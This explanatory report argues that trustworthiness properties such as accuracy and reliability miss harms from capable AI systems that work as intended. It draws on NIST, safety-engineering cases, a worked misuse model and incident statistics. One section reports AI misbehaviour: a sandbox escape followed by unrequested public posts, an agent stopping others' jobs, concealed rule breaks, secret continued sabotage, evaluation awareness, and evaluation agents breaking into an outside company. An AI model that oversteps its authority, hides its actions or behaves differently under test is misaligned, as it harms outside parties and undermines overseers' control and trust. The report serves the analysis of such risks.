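# Harms from AI systems that work as intended, and what trustworthiness properties can say about them

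## What do trustworthiness properties measure, and what do they leave out?

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for the guidelines, standards and benchmarks that set out the qualities an AI system should have, such as accuracy, reliability, security and fairness. Regulators, buyers and developers use these lists to judge whether a system is fit for use. Each quality corresponds to a way a system can fail. An inaccurate system gives false answers, for example, and an unfair one serves some groups worse than others. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it worked too well. Making it more accurate or reliable would not have removed the reason for withholding it. The lists fit such cases poorly, because the danger comes from a system competently doing what someone asks.

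A trustworthiness property is a quality that a framework asks an AI system to have. A property-based framework is any guideline, standard or benchmark that assesses a system against a list of these properties.

### The main lists

The most cited American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency of the US Department of Commerce responsible for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI in any sector. It treats risk in the ordinary engineering way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

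- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Of the seven properties, NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, so a system without them cannot count as trustworthy. It also treats accountability and transparency as relevant to every other property.

In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The same year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted five broader principles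 covering inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.

Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, defines trustworthiness terms, and NIST copies or adapts several of its definitions.

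NIST's 2023 text was still the current version in 2026. The agency's project page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision, and public announcements up to November 2026 show no finished replacement. Part of the revision is political. A note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to take out references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those edits concerns what a capable model might help somebody do. NIST has handled that matter in a separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on which it invited comments in November. (Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success that comes from having the AI system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies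 must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).)

### Four definitions and a triage tool

The definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to a simple system, such as a triage tool in a hospital emergency department. A nurse enters a new patient's complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and the tool returns an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait).

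NIST adopts the ISO/IEC definition of accuracy as "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values that people accept as true. The tool is inaccurate if it keeps returning level 4 for patients whom experienced doctors would put at level 2. A good average can hide the fact that a tool is right about most patients but regularly wrong about the elderly, which is a reason to break results down by segment, as NIST suggests testers may do.

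Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time under given conditions. A triage tool that freezes during the Saturday night rush is unreliable, even if it gives good answers the rest of the week.

Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Suppose the makers trained the tool on adults and the hospital then installs it in a children's ward, where a normal pulse is much faster. If the tool starts rating healthy children as emergencies, it lacks robustness. NIST also says that a robust system should keep potential harm to people small when it is used in an unexpected setting.

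The definition of "safe" differs in that it names harms. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state in which "human life, health, property ...". The triage tool could score 98 per cent for accuracy and still be unsafe if its few errors involved heart attacks. Even if it were always right, it could be unsafe if it took four minutes per patient and the queue backed up into the ambulance bay.

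In all four cases, the system fails to do its task or does it wrongly, unevenly or unstably. The definitions are designed to detect these failures, and they do so well. Each definition is a comparison. Accuracy compares an output with the right answer, reliability compares behaviour with a requirement, and robustness compares performance in new circumstances with performance in the old ones. Somebody has to supply the basis for comparison, which the property does not evaluate.

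If the hospital's owners begin using the output to turn away patients at levels 4 and 5 who cannot pay, the tool still returns the same numbers, just as close to the doctors' judgement, all night and in every ward. Its scores for accuracy, reliability and robustness do not change even though its use now harms people, because they do not measure whether the task should be done at all.

Of the listed properties, safety comes closest to covering harms from systems that work as intended. Read broadly, its definition covers both a person refused treatment and the target of a weapon that an AI system helped to design, since both are in danger. But the definition applies only "under defined conditions", and whoever writes the conditions decides whether they include a malicious user or a callous owner. NIST's guidance on the definition mostly supports the narrower reading. It does call on deployers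 and users to act responsibly, but its technical remedies are testing, real-time monitoring, and the power to shut down or correct systems that depart from "intended or expected functionality". The triage tool does not depart from the functionality its greedy owners intend.

General-purpose AI is harder to validate because it has no single intended use. NIST takes its definition of validation from an ISO standard, under which validating a system means confirming that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A triage tool has such a use, but a company may sell the same large language model to poets, accountants and chemists, who each decide what to use it for.

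### Requirements beyond performance

The lists of trustworthiness properties cover more than engineering. A system that performs exactly to specification can still be unfair if the specification disadvantages a group. The European experts' list includes human oversight and societal and environmental well-being, neither of which is just a matter of getting the right answer. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (Dacon, 2023) also includes well-being among its six dimensions, and it separates errors, such as poor performance, from outcomes, such as deliberate harm or damage to the climate.

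NIST's framework also allows for withholding a system that works. NIST writes that all parties share responsibility for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool for a given context or purpose", and one step in the framework is a formal decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework to the largest models and treats this decision as a priority. It also quotes NIST's advice that work on a system that presents unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk, should stop until the organisation can manage that risk.

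NIST's framework defines the trustworthiness properties, and the technical ones at least have established kinds of measurement. For the decision to proceed, it lists things to weigh, including the properties themselves and the relative risks, costs and benefits. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe a tolerance for risk and leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no rule exists. A developer who follows the framework will therefore face the question of whether a system should exist, but scores for accuracy and robustness will not help much in answering it.

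Widening the properties to cover every harm would set a standard that no capable AI system could meet. Dacon, for example, defines trustworthy AI as systems that benefit people and society "while posing no risk of potential harm", a condition that even a kitchen knife would fail.

### Capability and disposition

A model's capability is easy to confuse with its disposition. Its capability is what someone can get it to do if they try, and its disposition is what it tends to do when asked, including whether it refuses. A chatbot that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen shows a disposition. The refusal does not establish whether the chatbot lacks the capability, because a patient and skilled person might still get a usable explanation out of it.

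A model that is disposed to refuse harmful requests may still be capable of fulfilling them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards are easier to remove altogether from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may also have that skill, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. The report adds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it used to be.

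In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, and monitoring or access limits change who can use it and how freely, but none of these measures necessarily removes what the model is able to do.

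Trustworthiness properties cover both capabilities and dispositions, without distinguishing between them. A test of accuracy on medical questions measures a capability, and a higher score counts in the model's favour. A test of whether the model gives away personal data is closer to measuring a disposition. The technical properties have no way to count a capability against a model, so a model that answers virology questions more accurately counts only as better.

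### Intended by whom?

Phrases such as "works as intended" don't specify whose intention is meant. At least three parties have intentions for an AI system: the developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts it into a product or service, and the user who gives it a task. NIST acknowledges that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently. For the triage tool, the three parties are a software company, a hospital and a nurse, and they ordinarily want the same thing.

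Misuse is the use of a system to do harm, against its developer's intentions. For example, a thief might ask a general-purpose model for a convincing fake letter from a bank and get one. The system has then worked as its user intended, and poor performance would have protected the victim. Misuse therefore differs from failure, in which the user doesn't get what he wanted, and this difference matters for measurement.

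Four cases show how the intentions can come apart:

| Case | Developer's intention | Deployer's intention | User's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage tool rates a stroke as minor | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
| The hospital's owners use correct triage levels to turn poor patients away | Defeated, if the company built the tool to speed up care | Fulfilled | Defeated, if the nurse wanted the patients treated |
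| A thief gets a persuasive fraudulent letter from a chatbot | Defeated | Defeated | Fulfilled |
| A writing tool does work that a firm used to give to junior staff | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

The stroke is the standard case for a property-based framework. The writing tool differs from it most, because nobody who controlled the system wanted a different result, and any harm would fall on job-seekers, who don't appear in any of the columns.

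The thief's letter does involve a lack of robustness, because the developer trained the chatbot to refuse such requests and the refusal did not hold. But the damage also depends on how well the letter is written, which a test of how often the refusal breaks doesn't measure. Two chatbots might give way to the same trick equally often and score the same, even if one produces clumsy nonsense and the other produces a letter that helps a thief empty bank accounts. Security, another of NIST's characteristics, has a similar limit. An intruder who corrupts the data behind the triage tool makes it work badly for its rightful users, whereas a thief with an ordinary subscription attacks nobody's data and wants the system to work well.

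### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts its subject along lines close to these. The series followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to its advisory panel. In the edition of February 2026 Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

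- **Malicious use** covers criminal content such as scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** cover reliability challenges, such as fabricated information and flawed code, together with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.
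- **Systemic risks** result from wide deployment of capable systems across society, and cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make informed choices of their own. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for models that pose a risk of large-scale harm.)

Bengio and colleagues list eight risks, and reliability, the base of NIST's seven characteristics, is the heading for only one of them, under malfunctions. That count doesn't measure how much of what can go wrong the properties deal with, because the list doesn't weight risks by likelihood or severity and this edition covers only those that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It therefore leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered and which property-based frameworks treat at length. The list does show that when a large group of specialists sorted risks by how the harm comes about,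 most of their headings covered risks where an unreliable system would often be less dangerous than a reliable one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, similarly lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as separate sources of harm.

The categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues discuss manipulation under malicious use, yet they include companion apps that foster dependence as a result of developers tuning them to hold users' attention, which involves no malicious user. Loss of control counts as a malfunction because nobody wants it, but the report links it to improvement in areas such as autonomous operation, so this risk also grows as the systems get better at their work.

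## Why can better performance raise risk?

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and missiles have long known that a machine can hurt people without breaking. The case for treating a highly capable AI model as a danger builds on this with the stronger claim that the harm can grow as the machine gets better at its work.

### Reliable machines that do harm

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that engineers confuse safety with reliability. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability much as NIST does, except as a probability of meeting requirements. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A component fails only when it doesn't meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody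 designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxic material into the surroundings.

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident of this sort at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every part had worked as specified, and more reliable parts would have produced the same discharge.

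*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that employees who do their jobs reliably may also compromise safety if the organisation's main goal conflicts with it. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch needed for the International Space Station, which reinforced the message that the schedule mattered most.

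These cases show that reliability doesn't guarantee safety. Leveson also gives an example that supports a stronger claim, that more reliability can mean less safety. Strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. The stronger tank is more dangerous if the damage grows faster than the frequency shrinks.

Leveson grants that safety and reliability overlap. Commercial aviation has improved safety by setting reliability targets for components. This has worked partly because aircraft designs change slowly, so engineers can apply what they learn from each accident to the next model. Frontier AI lacks this advantage. Leveson's work also applies only partly to misuse, because she studies unplanned accidents, whereas a poisoner or hacker plans the harm and wants the system to work smoothly.

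Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and complements ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. Suppose an automatic emergency brake mistakes a metal sign above a motorway for a stationary lorry and stops the car in fast traffic. The radar works and the software runs as written, but the design isn't good enough for that stretch of road. ISO 21448 calls this a functional insufficiency. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be steering itself.

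ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The usual fix for a functional insufficiency is a system that performs better, such as a brake that can distinguish a sign from a lorry. The standard therefore extends safety beyond broken parts, but under it better performance still goes with greater safety.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses terms from earlier work to distinguish competence-based hazards, in which a model succeeds at something people don't want, from incompetence-based hazards, in which it fails at something they do want. Chin lists "Create trustworthy AI" as a measure for managing only the incompetence-based hazards. For competence-based hazards, Chin lists capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Chin examines six catastrophic risks and classifies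 those from mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence and a sudden loss of control as competence-based, and none of the six as purely incompetence-based.

Chin gives no argument for the allocation of remedies, and the table has one entry for each kind of hazard, so it supports only weak conclusions. An evaluation is also an odd remedy, since finding out that a model can help with a weapon doesn't reduce the danger. Still, the division includes a harm that a more skilful system makes more likely, which the reactor and emergency brake examples leave out.

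### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Scores for accuracy, reliability and robustness measure how well a system does the tasks that people give it.
2. Some people want to use AI systems for harmful projects, which do more damage if the system does its part well.
3. The skills that make a system better at harmless tasks also make it better at some harmful ones.
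4. Refusals, access limits and other barriers don't improve enough to cancel the gain in skill.
5. The added harm is greater than the harm that the improvement prevents, through fewer failures and better defences.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, better scores go with more expected harm from misuse. Adding premise 5 gives a much broader conclusion, that better scores go with more total harm. A person can accept the first conclusion and reject the second, as many defenders of capable models do.

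The claim about scores follows from the definitions of the technical properties. The argument concerns performance at tasks, so it doesn't apply to scores for how well refusals hold up against trickery, where a better score means less misuse.

Skilled help plausibly makes harmful projects worse, but some much more than others. A swindler who sends out a million letters can succeed even if most of them are clumsy. Someone trying to break into a company's network or grow a pathogen must get many steps right with little room for error, so competent help matters far more. Incompetent help can also hurt people, for instance when bad advice starts a fire in a home laboratory.

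The more general a system is, the more likely its harmless and harmful skills are to go together. Teaching a hospital triage tool to read children's pulse rates does not help anyone build a bomb. But in a general-purpose model, the knowledge that helps a medical researcher may also help a poisoner, and the ability to find flaws in a program can be used to report them or to exploit them. In such cases, Chin treats the capability itself as the hazard, a potential source of harm that causes actual harm only if something releases it.

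The premise about barriers is the easiest to dispute, because a developer who improves a model's skills usually works on its refusals as well. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, attempts to get the model to cooperate with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was already very low. Mythos Preview was also much better at exploiting software flaws, so the argument depends on whether its skills or its refusals improved more.

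### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the details. A company runs an AI system that does a million one-step tasks a year, and each failure costs $50. Ten users are attempting a harmful project that takes ten steps and does $5 million in damage if every step succeeds. One failed step ends the project. The system has the same chance of success, *p*, at every step, harmless or harmful.

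When *p* is 0.90, the system fails at 100,000 ordinary tasks, which costs 5.0 million dollars. An attacker's chance of completing all ten steps is 0.90 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. With ten attackers, each of whom would cause a loss of 5 million dollars by succeeding, expected losses from misuse are 17.4 million dollars.

The engineers then raise *p* to 0.99. Ordinary failures drop to 10,000, and their cost falls to $0.5 million. An attacker's chance of finishing rises to about 0.90, which raises expected misuse losses to $45.2 million. Every measure of reliability has improved, but the company saves only $4.5 million on failures while expected misuse losses rise by $27.8 million.

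In millions of dollars, the total expected loss is

L(*p*) = 50(1 − *p*) + 50*p*¹⁰

The first term is the cost of ordinary failures, which falls linearly as the system improves. The second is the cost of misuse, which stays close to zero over much of the range of *p* and then climbs steeply, because an attacker's project succeeds only if all ten steps do. At *p* = 0.5, an attacker finishes about one project in a thousand. Improving the system lowers the total cost until *p* reaches roughly 0.77, where the total is about 15 million dollars, and raises it after that.

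The result is sensitive to almost everything in the set-up, as a few changes show:

| Change to the example | Total expected loss at *p* = 0.90 ($ million) | Total expected loss at *p* = 0.99 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 45.7 |
| One attacker | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Two attackers | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Steps succeed or fail in linked pairs | 34.5 | 48.0 |
| All ten steps succeed or fail together | 50.0 | 50.0 |
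| Attackers may retry each failed step once | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Defenders with the same system cover half the targets | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| Defenders with the same system cover four-fifths of the targets | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| The better system also refuses half the harmful projects | 22.4 | 23.1 |

The improvement prevents more harm than it adds if there is only one attacker, but not if there are two. The number of ordinary tasks also matters. If the system did more than about 6.2 million of them a year, the harm avoided through fewer failures would outweigh the harm done by all ten attackers. So the argument is strongest where a rare successful attack does enormous damage, and weakest for a widely used system whose worst misuse is minor.

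Multiplying 0.90 by itself ten times assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Leveson notes that the nuclear industry calculated very low accident probabilities by assuming that its barriers fail independently, because they relied on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software, Leveson adds, invalidates that assumption. An AI model that does all ten steps is likewise a common factor, because it may be accurate on the whole subject or wrong about it from the start.

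Some informal evidence suggests that successes cluster. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a given rate. If long tasks were strings of independent steps, the horizon for 50 per cent success would be about three times the horizon for 80 per cent success. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* puts the usual ratio at five or six, though this is one reader's recollection. If it is right, long tasks are less fragile than the basic example assumes, and a mediocre system already offers an attacker more than the 0.35 in that example. In the extreme case where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the reduction in harm from failures and the increase in harm from misuse cancel exactly.

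Letting attackers try again has a similar effect. An attacker who can see that a step has failed, and repeat it, finishes about 90 per cent of projects even with the poorer system, so the improvement to 0.99 changes little. The example therefore exaggerates how much the poorer system's unreliability protects against a patient attacker who can check the results.

Defence can reverse the result. Suppose the owners of some of the targets use the same system for a ten-step job, such as finding and closing the holes in their network, and that finishing it stops the attack. Higher reliability then helps them just as it helps the attackers. If these owners hold about two-thirds of the targets, the improvement leaves the total loss unchanged, and if they hold more, it reduces the loss. The assumption that every completed defence works and arrives in time is generous, because a patch may take a company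 months to install, and for some weapons no patch exists.

The last row of the table quantifies the premise about barriers. If a better system also stops half the harmful projects, the total is almost unchanged. For the upgrade to be clearly safe, refusals would have to stop more than half of them and keep working against persistent attackers.

The estimate also has to account for who the attackers are. An expert who could finish the project nine times in ten without AI gains essentially nothing from a system that gives the same odds. The extra losses in the example come entirely from people who couldn't have finished it without AI. Careful analysts therefore start from a particular adversary and estimate uplift and marginal risk.

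The example also understates the benefits of better performance, because it gives the harmless customers only one-step tasks. If ten researchers were attempting ten-step projects worth 5 million dollars each, the improvement would add 27.8 million dollars to their expected results, enough to offset the added harm from misuse. That might justify releasing the better system, but the added misuse would still occur, and the victims of the attacks might not be among those who benefit from the research.

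So the arithmetic supports fairly well the narrower conclusion that misuse losses rise with performance. They do so under most of these assumptions, often faster than performance itself. Total losses may or may not rise for a given system, and we can't tell which from a reliability score, since every row of the table compares the same two scores, 0.90 and 0.99.

### Rarer misbehaviour, worse consequences

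In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document of test results, with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, but it also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any so far. Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour follows the goals and limits that its developer set.

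To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can lead them to more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. It often uses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, and because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less.

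Leveson's pressure tank has the same structure, and so does a simple multiplication. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task, people give it three times as many unsupervised tasks, and each incident does four times the damage. The expected harm is six times what it was, although the rate of misbehaviour has halved. (These numbers are invented too.)

The statement was based on specific incidents. In one test, a researcher had a simulated user tell an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and send a message if it succeeded. The model escaped, gained broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another early version was asked to stop one evaluation job and stopped everyone's similar jobs as well, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, early versions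 broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. In tests that isolated a model's tendencies, every version of Mythos Preview the company had used looked less risky than Opus 4.6. The added risk came from what the model could do and from the new jobs people gave it.

This claim differs from the one about misuse. In the worked example, the attacker asks for something harmful and gets it, whereas in Anthropic's cases the user makes a legitimate request and the model carries it out in a way the user didn't want. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on harm from a model's own autonomous actions, explicitly excludes intentional misuse and honest mistakes from its threat model. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".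 The statement about the best-aligned model is therefore not evidence that stronger models lead to more misuse, and the tests of cooperation with misuse suggested the opposite.

The two claims also pose different problems for a property-based framework. If a model stops everybody's jobs, a count of failures includes that incident but gives it the same weight as a misplaced comma. A framework could correct this by weighting each failure by its consequences. Weighting can't account for a model that competently helps an attacker, because no task has failed.

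Both halves of Anthropic's verdict warrant caution, partly because the company was assessing its own product. The most severe incidents all involved versions older than the one it released, and its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding work, and none in the final version. However, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. Evidence from inside the model also suggested unwritten reasoning about a possible test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, which makes the model's good results weaker evidence. Anthropic nevertheless continued to call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model in the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

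Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the mountain guide comparison reduces AI risk to a matter of trust between an expert and a client who has chosen to climb. They would compare the model to an airliner's engine, and to some extent to the airliner itself, with the public as passengers who can't opt out. The objection is fair about consent, because many of the people a reckless agent might harm never hired it. It doesn't affect the reasoning about frequency and damage, since an engine that fails less often can still be used to carry more people on more dangerous routes.

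Verma and Tkeshelashvili also point to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Mythos Preview a record of work in which the model had already begun to sabotage a project. The model continued the sabotage about twice as often as its predecessors did, mostly in secret, though it never started any on its own in those tests. "Best-aligned" thus describes the model's average behaviour more than its behaviour once something has already gone wrong.

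### Agents that exceed their authority

Some incidents are hard to classify as either misuse or misbehaviour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company, but the agents carried one out competently, and the evaluation was meant to test their skill at attacking computers.

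Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of carrying it out. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. For an agent in a hacking test, the mission is to solve the problem and the constraint is to stay inside the test. An agent that goes outside the test may serve the mission well while breaking the constraint.

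OpenAI meant the limits to be part of the task, so by its standards the event was a failure. The event also showed skill, and would have counted as such in a score for hacking ability. Anthropic's sandbox test had a similarly mixed result on a smaller scale. The user had asked for the escape and the message, but not for the public posts. A single pass or fail for the whole episode would hide either the success or the unrequested posts.

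The two aspects should be measured separately because improvement affects them differently. Anthropic's own risk assessment does this, estimating how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent strays outside its authorised scope in one run out of a hundred, and that one in a hundred of those runs ends in a break-in, which makes one break-in per 10,000 runs. Its successor strays half as often, but half of the runs in which it strays end in a break-in, which makes 25 per 10,000. The successor would score better on both a test of obedience and a test of hacking skill, even though it causes more break-ins.

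Training an agent to respect its limits is a familiar repair, and a framework could fairly easily add staying within authorised scope to its list of properties. The Hugging Face incident is therefore a weaker example for the central argument than a model that obediently helps a criminal. It is also a reason not to sort harms too neatly into competence and incompetence. Chin classes a sudden loss of control over an AI system as a competent risk, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a malfunction. Both choices are reasonable, but anyone who counts incidents by cause has to pick one, and that choice affects how many harms seem to come from systems that worked.

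## How many recorded harms come from systems that worked?

Counting incidents by cause requires a collection of them, and one of the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project launched in November 2020. Its editors gather news coverage, partly from public submissions, and merge reports of the same event into one numbered entry. An alleged harm or near miss qualifies if an AI system played a part in it, whether or not the system malfunctioned. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in April 2026. A similar monitor run by the OECD, which uses language models to sort the news, held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 events that could plausibly have led to one. At least one of these collections must be incomplete, and probably both are, since their incident counts differ by a factor of six.

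### Six mechanisms of harm

The most useful study of causes is *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 AIID incidents, tracing the chain of events in each from the system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns, or mechanisms, in these chains. Because the incidents were not chosen at random, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023, Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

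| Mechanism | What happens | Who intends the harm | Is the AI system at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people | Developer and usually user | No |
| Misuse | Someone uses the system to do harm, against its developer's intentions | User | No, though a safeguard may have given way |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does, and harm follows | Attacker | Yes, it has a security weakness |
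| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased results | Nobody | Yes |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's mistakes or overrule it don't | Nobody | Usually, along with its overseers |
| Integration harm | A functioning system does harm as an unintended side effect of its setting | Nobody | No |

Hoffmann sorts the mechanisms by intention. Their definitions also show whether the system was at fault, but the answer is unclear for oversight failures and attacks. In one oversight case, both the software and its overseers failed. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people sitting an English exam for someone else, and the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, and they still did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government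 then cancelled visas and began deportations. Attacks are unclear because a user who tricks a chatbot into writing malware is both attacking the system and misusing it, so one person classifying the incident might record a fault where another records none.

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, appearing in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't determine whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model produced a given fake video. This uncertainty hardly affects a count of systems that worked, since the user got what they wanted either way, though a regulator deciding whom to pursue needs to know the difference.

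No AI failure appeared in 111 incidents, so working systems caused at most about 56 per cent of the harms. The real share is probably lower, because attacks and oversight failures may account for some of the 111. The 48 unsettled cases alone make up 24 per cent, but an incident can have several mechanisms, so some of these may also involve a failure. A fair guess is that working systems caused between a quarter and a half of the harms in this sample.

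### Intentional and unintentional harm

*The AI Risk Repository*, by MIT researchers (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It labels each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional), and whether it arises before or after deployment. The frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, and intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent. These are shares of the risks experts have written down, so they don't show how often any of them has happened.

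Applying the same labels to incidents gets closer to that. Of the 988 incidents classified automatically on an AI Incident Database page, 560 are labelled unintentional and 416, or 42 per cent, intentional. MIT's own incident tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, puts the intentional share at about half. An early CSET scheme, which the AI Incident Database also displays, gave very different results for 100 incidents: 72 accidents, 24 unclear and only 4 deliberate or expected.

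The jump from 4 per cent to half isn't a clean trend, because the schemes differ. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose tracker uses a single scheme, reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Malicious use, mostly fraud and targeted manipulation, is now the largest category, followed by system failures.

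When a harm is intentional, the system usually worked. Integration harms also involve no fault but are unintentional, so the intentional share is a rough lower bound on the share of harms from working systems. The label for whether a human or an AI caused the harm is less helpful. Of the 988 incidents, 699 are labelled as caused by an AI system and 281 as caused by a human. Since 416 incidents are intentional, at least 135 of those must have a non-human cause, nearly always an AI system. Perhaps the classifier attributes some deepfakes to the software rather than to the person who requested them. An incident labelled as caused by AI therefore didn't necessarily involve a faulty system.

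A language model assigns the tracker's labels, and the tracker's makers have so far checked this method against two human experts on ten incidents. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), all eight models tested agreed with the experts' final causal labels more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. That is encouraging for the labels on intention, but ten incidents is a very small sample.

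Most of the growth comes from synthetic media. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos have featured in more incidents than driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews linked 179 of the database's 346 incidents from 2025 to deepfakes. Possible explanations include better fakes and easier access. Hoffmann notes that image generators had existed since about 2017, but incidents surged once "nudify" apps and video generators became widely available.

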